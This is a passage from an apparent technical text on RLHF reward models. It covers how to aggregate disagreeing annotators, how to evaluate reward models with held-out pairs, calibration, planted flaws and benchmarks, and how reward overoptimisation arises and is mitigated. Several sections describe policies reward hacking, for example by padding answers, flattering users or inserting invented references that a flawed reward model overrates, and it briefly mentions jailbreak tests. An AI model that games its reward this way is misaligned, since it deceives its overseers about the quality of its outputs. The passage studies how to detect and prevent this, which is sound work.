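The researchers used Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, to compare an ordinary reward model with one that predicts several possible scores for each answer. They tested both on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The ordinary model, trained on all the data, scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreaks. The other model did so for 32% when the researchers ranked answers by its average score, but for only 13% when they used a very pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of its predicted range. With the pessimistic estimate, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared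 with 68% for the ordinary model.

The annotators in this experiment disagreed because they had different instructions. Pessimism is a sensible response to possible harm, but in matters of taste the same rule would favour a poem that nobody minds over one that half of readers love and half dislike. *Diverging Preferences* also trained models that predict a distribution. They were better than standard reward models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

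Preference pairs alone do not determine the scale of the predicted spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with two coarse labels per completion, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds of 0 and 2, if 84% of judgements put a completion above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinions of that completion vary more.

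The method beat other reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and also led to better policies. To save money, the researchers derived the coarse labels from existing reward models or from scores that AI judges could supply. These labels can set the scale, but a single score for a completion doesn't show how much people disagree about it. Measuring that would require several people to label the same completion.

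### Serving groups and individuals

A predicted spread shows that people disagree, but it doesn't show what a particular user wants. If two equally common groups have different favourite answers, and each group values its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, a policy that treats all users alike gives an average utility of at most 0.5. A policy conditioned on the user's group can give everyone a utility of 1.

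Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes group membership into account. Groups may overlap, so 20 groups allow about a million combinations of membership, and a separate policy for each would have almost no data. Their method needs only one comparison per person, and the number of people it requires grows slowly with the number of groups. But it needs enough people from each group, so a group that makes up 1% of users requires a sample about ten times as large as one that makes up 10%.

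The method guarantees every named group the same worst-case factor that Nash learning guarantees the population as a whole. When members of a group share a favourite answer, the guarantee is much better. The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The best fixed choice would have given the worst-served group 8% more utility than the new method did, and 28% more than Nash learning did. Coffee drinkers choosing from four options are a much simpler case than chatbot users. The developer also has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each.

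Developers can instead use a mixture model to try to infer types of annotator from the labels, so nobody has to state their income or nationality. This requires knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator, and the developer still has to work out which type a new user belongs to. A personal reward model learns from each user's own labels. It suits preferences about length or format, but it also learns the user's mistakes, so someone who rewards agreement with a false belief will get more of that agreement.

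Choosing a more representative panel changes whose preferences enter the data. In the opening example, B would come first if the minority made up at least 44% of the annotators. A random sample of 40 people from that population, about the number of contractors who worked on InstructGPT, would reach that share roughly 30% of the time. Small panels can therefore reverse a ranking by chance, and InstructGPT's contractors were not a random sample of any population. The reward model would still rank A first with a perfectly representative panel, because choosing different annotators does not change how the model adds up their labels.

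| Remedy | Extra cost | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Little beyond a larger output head | The developer knows how cautious to be when opinions vary |
| Coarse quality labels | Two labels per completion, cheap if a model supplies them | The labels reflect people's judgements |
| Mixture of types | Several linked comparisons per annotator | People fall into a few stable types |
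| Known groups | Enough people from each group | Membership is known and predicts preferences |
| Personal reward model | Several labels from every user | A user's approval is a good guide to quality |
| Chosen panel | Recruitment, and more people | The developer has chosen the right population |

### The case for a single score

Many comparisons don't need a model of annotators' different tastes. *Diverging Preferences* counted 61% of pairs in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2 as undisputed. When one answer gives the right dose of a medicine and the other doesn't, such a model adds work and may treat an annotator's mistake as a preference.

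A developer may also want the model to follow a written rule even when most annotators prefer something else. *Diverging Preferences* gives two examples: refusing whenever any user thinks the model should, and asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. Averaging annotators' opinions on each case would make the model's behaviour less predictable and the rule harder to inspect. The study also found that AI judges tend to pick a clear winner on disputed pairs and can penalise models for following such rules. A developer who adopts a rule therefore needs labels that reward following it.

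A written policy still leaves the problem of combining preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. Their proofs then mean that a completion can score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. They consider their results more relevant to a few principles than to a large group of annotators, because such a group seldom agrees unanimously. With principles, though, a developer can see which ones conflict and decide which should take priority.

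A single score also does not require one answer for everybody. The reward model takes the prompt as input, so its score can depend on whether a user asks for a short answer or says they are a beginner. Annotators who disagree about length in general may agree on which answer suits a user who asked for a short one. Income is a harder case, because a student who has never heard of Pell Grants has no reason to mention their income.

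## Testing the reward model before and during reinforcement learning

After a developer chooses whose preferences to combine and fits a reward model to them, a few inexpensive tests can reveal many of the model's faults before reinforcement learning begins. Other faults appear only when the policy starts producing completions unlike any the annotators judged.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The usual first test is to hold out some labelled pairs and count how often the reward model scores the chosen completion higher. When the pairs come from rankings, as InstructGPT's did, the same completion appears in more than one pair, so a developer who splits the pairs at random will test the model on text it saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

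"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether reward models had learned only the habits of particular people. The researchers split their contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each group left out. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the contractors, though the same researchers had selected and instructed all of them.

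An accuracy of 72.4% sounds poor, but the labels contain mistakes too. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, which implies that each label is right about 84% of the time if mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair. A perfect reward model would then match only 84% of the labels. A model that is right on a share a of pairs matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

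0.84a + 0.16(1 − a) = 0.724

This gives a ≈ 0.83, so InstructGPT's reward model would be right on about 83% of pairs.

The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. If the contractors were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would agree just as often, but no model could match more than 72.6% of their labels, and InstructGPT's would almost reach that limit. The agreement rate alone places the ceiling between 73% and 84%. Collecting four or more labels on some of the held-out pairs would help estimate it.

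The calculation fails when annotators share the same errors. Suppose they choose the better completion 84% of the time on four fifths of pairs, and the worse completion 84% of the time on the rest. They agree with each other as often as if they had chosen the better completion 84% of the time on every pair, but a reward model that always prefers the better completion matches only 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or 70%, of their labels. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes matches 84%, so the worse model gets the higher accuracy.

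### Calibration

The Bradley-Terry model turns each score gap into a probability, which the developer can also check. Suppose the reward model predicts a 90% preference on 500 held-out pairs, but the labels agree with it on only 75% of them. Its score gap on these pairs is about 2.2, twice the 1.1 that 75% agreement implies. If the gaps are also twice as large as they should be at other confidence levels, halving every score corrects them. This leaves accuracy unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. An overconfident reward model can therefore make an otherwise sensible penalty far too weak.

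A model can be well calibrated on average while being overconfident about medicine and underconfident about poetry, so it helps to check calibration separately for each kind of prompt that has enough pairs. Good calibration is not evidence that the labels are right. If 70% of annotators prefer the worse of two answers because it flatters them, a model that predicts a 70% preference for that answer is perfectly calibrated.

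### Pairs with a planted difference

A developer can check whether the labels are right by making pairs whose correct order is known. For example, they could take 200 correct answers and write three variants of each: one with a wrong figure, one padded with repetition, and one that opens by praising the user's question. Each variant should differ from the original in only one way, because a variant that is both wrong and shorter would test two things at once.

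The size of each effect matters as well as its direction. Suppose the wrong figure lowers the score by 0.2 points on average and the padding raises it by 0.3. The reward model may score the plain correct answer above the plain wrong one in nearly every pair, yet it will usually score a padded wrong answer above a plain correct one. Adding a neutral paraphrase as a fourth variant shows how much scores move when nothing important has changed.

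Giving the same pairs to annotators helps to find the cause. If they also prefer the padded answers, the reward model probably learned this preference from their labels. If they don't, the fault more likely came from the choice of completions or from training. But these tests cover only the faults somebody thought to plant, and a policy's own errors may be harder to spot.

### Public benchmarks

Public benchmarks offer many more test cases than most developers could write. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users and previously unreleased. On most of them, the reward model has to score one correct completion above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The highest-scoring model in the paper, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%.

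| Area | What the reward model has to recognise | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | A completion without false statements | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | A completion that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | A correct solution | 77.6% |
| Safety | An appropriate refusal or answer | 96.7% |
| Focus | A completion that stays on topic | 98.4% |
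| Ties | Several equally correct answers | 81.2% |

The ties area contains questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. This tests whether the model has learned a preference where there is no reason for one. No area isolates length or flattery, so the planted pairs are still necessary.

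Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would do this only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

A developer mainly wants to know whether a reward model with a better benchmark score produces a better policy. Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers by the supervised Tulu 3 model, and measured the picked answers on seven standard tests. The test results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. The researchers then trained the same Tulu 3 model with PPO against 17 reward models. Benchmark scores distinguished poor reward models from adequate ones, but all the reward models that suited the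 policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

Whether the reward model and the policy had a common origin mattered more. Reward models built from a different line of models, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, often gave much worse results despite high benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. Their results also cast doubt on the habit of training reward models for a single pass over the data, since eight of their 18 best models were trained for two.

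Other studies have found weaker links. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) tested generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The accuracy of their verdicts on three benchmarks correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies (0.22 to 0.38). On one of these benchmarks, HelpSteer3, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to predict much. A HelpSteer3 score that also took the written reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users, reports that its scores correlate more closely with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-n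 sampling and PPO.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's results, under conditions that should have favoured accuracy. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed, so the models differed mainly in how much noise they had learned. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the chosen answers in the test pairs were already very good, presumably because PPO moves the policy towards such answers. A test set whose pairs are easy to judge because the rejected answers are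 bad therefore leaves out the comparisons that matter later in training.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every completion correctly and still be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Algorithms such as PPO make a completion more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below, in proportion to the difference. If three answers score 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02, the policy barely changes, even if their order is correct.

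Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which for one prompt is

Var = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

where y and y′ are two completions sampled independently from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −⅓. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying all scores by a constant also changes the variance, so a developer should put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

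The team tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a strong public reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of completions from the policy and from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by moving the ground truth's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
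|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's completions | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and uninformative, so they don't mean that accuracy usually hurts. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

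High reward variance does not help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a further experiment with public reward models, Razin and colleagues found that training with the highest-variance model increased that model's scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. The best reward model also differed between policies. A developer can check variance and accuracy before training by sampling ten or more completions per prompt from the policy, measuring how much their scores vary, and having people compare some of them.

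Some ranking errors do little damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that a completion scoring below the policy's average generally becomes less likely, whatever its rank among other low scorers. If the average is 2, scoring a bad answer 1 and a slightly better one 0.5 is harmless, but scoring the bad answer 4 does damage. The paper also proves that underrating a mediocre answer can help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model scores the mediocre answer −1 instead, the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

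They used the first point to define a modified accuracy that ignores errors among completions below the policy's average. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Short trial runs of reinforcement learning are therefore still more informative than any score developers can calculate beforehand.

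### Errors too rare for a test set

Suppose one completion in 10,000 contains a long list of invented references, and the reward model scores these completions far too highly. It ranks all other completions perfectly. Only about one test pair in 5,000 would include such a completion, so the reward model's accuracy could be 99.98%. Reinforcement learning could still train the policy to put invented references in every answer. The reward model would then have low error, but the policy would have high regret, meaning that it performs far worse than the best policy available.

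Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a condition under which this cannot happen. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true reward among the starting policy's outputs. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the new policy's completions, minus 1. A policy that stays close to its starting point has a small χ², so a gain in score guarantees a real gain. A policy that puts invented references in every answer makes those completions 10,000 times likelier, and χ² is 9,999. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the score would have to rise by 44 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

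### How overoptimisation develops

Measuring overoptimisation takes so many judgements that collecting them from people would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated annotator. They had it label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the simulated annotator to score the results. Both models' scores rose at first, but the simulated annotator's score then levelled off and fell while the small model's continued to rise.

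Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The simulated annotator's score, relative to the start, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first and β how quickly it goes wrong. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The formula for best-of-n held up well in a real prediction: the team chose it using samples of up to 1,000 completions, and it then matched results for up to 60,000.

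If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1 point when d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. By the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, 16 samples correspond to a KL divergence of about 1.8. In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain, which takes about 148 samples to reach. The close link between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results is therefore evidence about mild optimisation, not about how a reward model will hold up in a long training run.

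Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method does not apply to the other.

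The fall in quality is a useful clue. If a reward model's errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

points of quality. This is always positive, so random error of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to completions unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better among the completions that annotators saw, and the reward model would go on rewarding length long after it had stopped helping.

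The simulated annotator is also the experiment's main limitation, because its judgements count as the truth. These curves would therefore not show any decline that real annotators failed to notice.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to DPO and similar methods. Treating GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth, it finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, so the problem remains without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove it either and may have made it worse.

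*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In its theoretical model, the gain in quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality among completions, and p is the share of completions relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

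In simulations with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator, the best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The researchers selected among existing samples instead of training policies, and they have not yet tested the law with human labels.

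### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

Overoptimisation results from assuming that labels generalise to completions nobody has judged. To reduce it, a developer can keep the policy's outputs close to the judged completions, make the reward model score unfamiliar ones more conservatively, or have people judge them.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with a language model, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty and rose to 16.8 with a well-chosen KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the penalty were equally good at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The two results are compatible, because a penalty can prevent a collapse without making the policy better at a given KL divergence. A developer who stops training at the right moment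 might do as well. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on the training settings.

The KL penalty is weak against rare completions with very high scores. In the example of the invented references, a model that puts them in every answer has a KL divergence of only 9.2, so with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 the penalty is 0.18 points. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence instead, because it grows much faster when rare completions become common. In their language-model experiment, this raised the true reward to 16.9, but the improvement over the KL penalty was too small to distinguish from chance.

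Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. Suppose a completion with a probability of one in a million gets a score of 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises its average score by 100 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.08, even if its other answers do not improve. They prove that whenever errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they grow, some policies can gain unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality instead.

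The two public reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. The best example they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of 0.02 points. This is reassuring about those models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Capping the score rules out unlimited reward, and reading the highest-scoring completions in each batch is an easy way to find text that the model overrates.

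An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for instance from different random starting points. Their scores tend to be similar for familiar completions and may differ for strange ones. Suppose three models score one answer 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and another 1, 2 and 6. Both answers average 3, but if the developer uses the lowest score, the first is ahead by 1.9 points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites two studies of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation. One study's title includes the conclusion that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles can't correct a mistake that annotators share, because every model learns it from the same labels.

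Fresh labels address the problem directly, at the cost of more annotation. If a developer divides training into k equal stages and collects new comparisons before each, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Going from one stage to four adds 1.4βd to the final quality, and going from four to 16 adds the same amount. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each stage add up. The team tested neither assumption. The formula must also fail when the stages become very short.

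### Checks during the run

Developers cannot detect overoptimisation from the reward model's average score, because the score usually keeps rising while it happens. They should save checkpoints during training and have people compare each checkpoint's completions with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote which. Preferably, these people should not have supplied any of the training labels.

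The reward model's scores give a rough prediction that can be tested against human comparisons. If the average score has risen by 2 points, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer the new completions about 88% of the time. A measured rate of 60% means that much of the increase doesn't reflect what people prefer. Detecting small changes between checkpoints takes large samples, since the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points with 400 comparisons. Average length, disagreement within an ensemble and results on tests with checkable answers are easier to track, and a sudden change in any of them is a good reason to collect human comparisons early.

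Each symptom below can have other causes, so the last column gives a way to confirm the likely one.

| Symptom | Assumption that has probably failed | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Even the best of 64 samples from the supervised model are poor | Demonstrators show the wanted behaviour | Have experts grade the demonstrations |
| The reward model predicts one annotator's labels no better than chance | Annotators work in good faith | Check that person's answers to shared questions |
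| Accuracy is near 50% on one kind of prompt | Annotators have a preference | Repeat some of those pairs in a later session |
| Annotators' approval rises while checkable errors increase | Mistakes are random | Give annotators pairs with planted errors |
| Accuracy falls sharply on unseen annotators | Annotators can be treated as one person | Look for consistent differences between people across linked pairs |
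| Scores rise while blind human ratings fall | Labels carry over to new completions | Label pairs from the latest policy and measure accuracy on them |
| Scores barely rise at all | Possibly none, if the scores are too close together | Measure reward variance on the policy's own completions |
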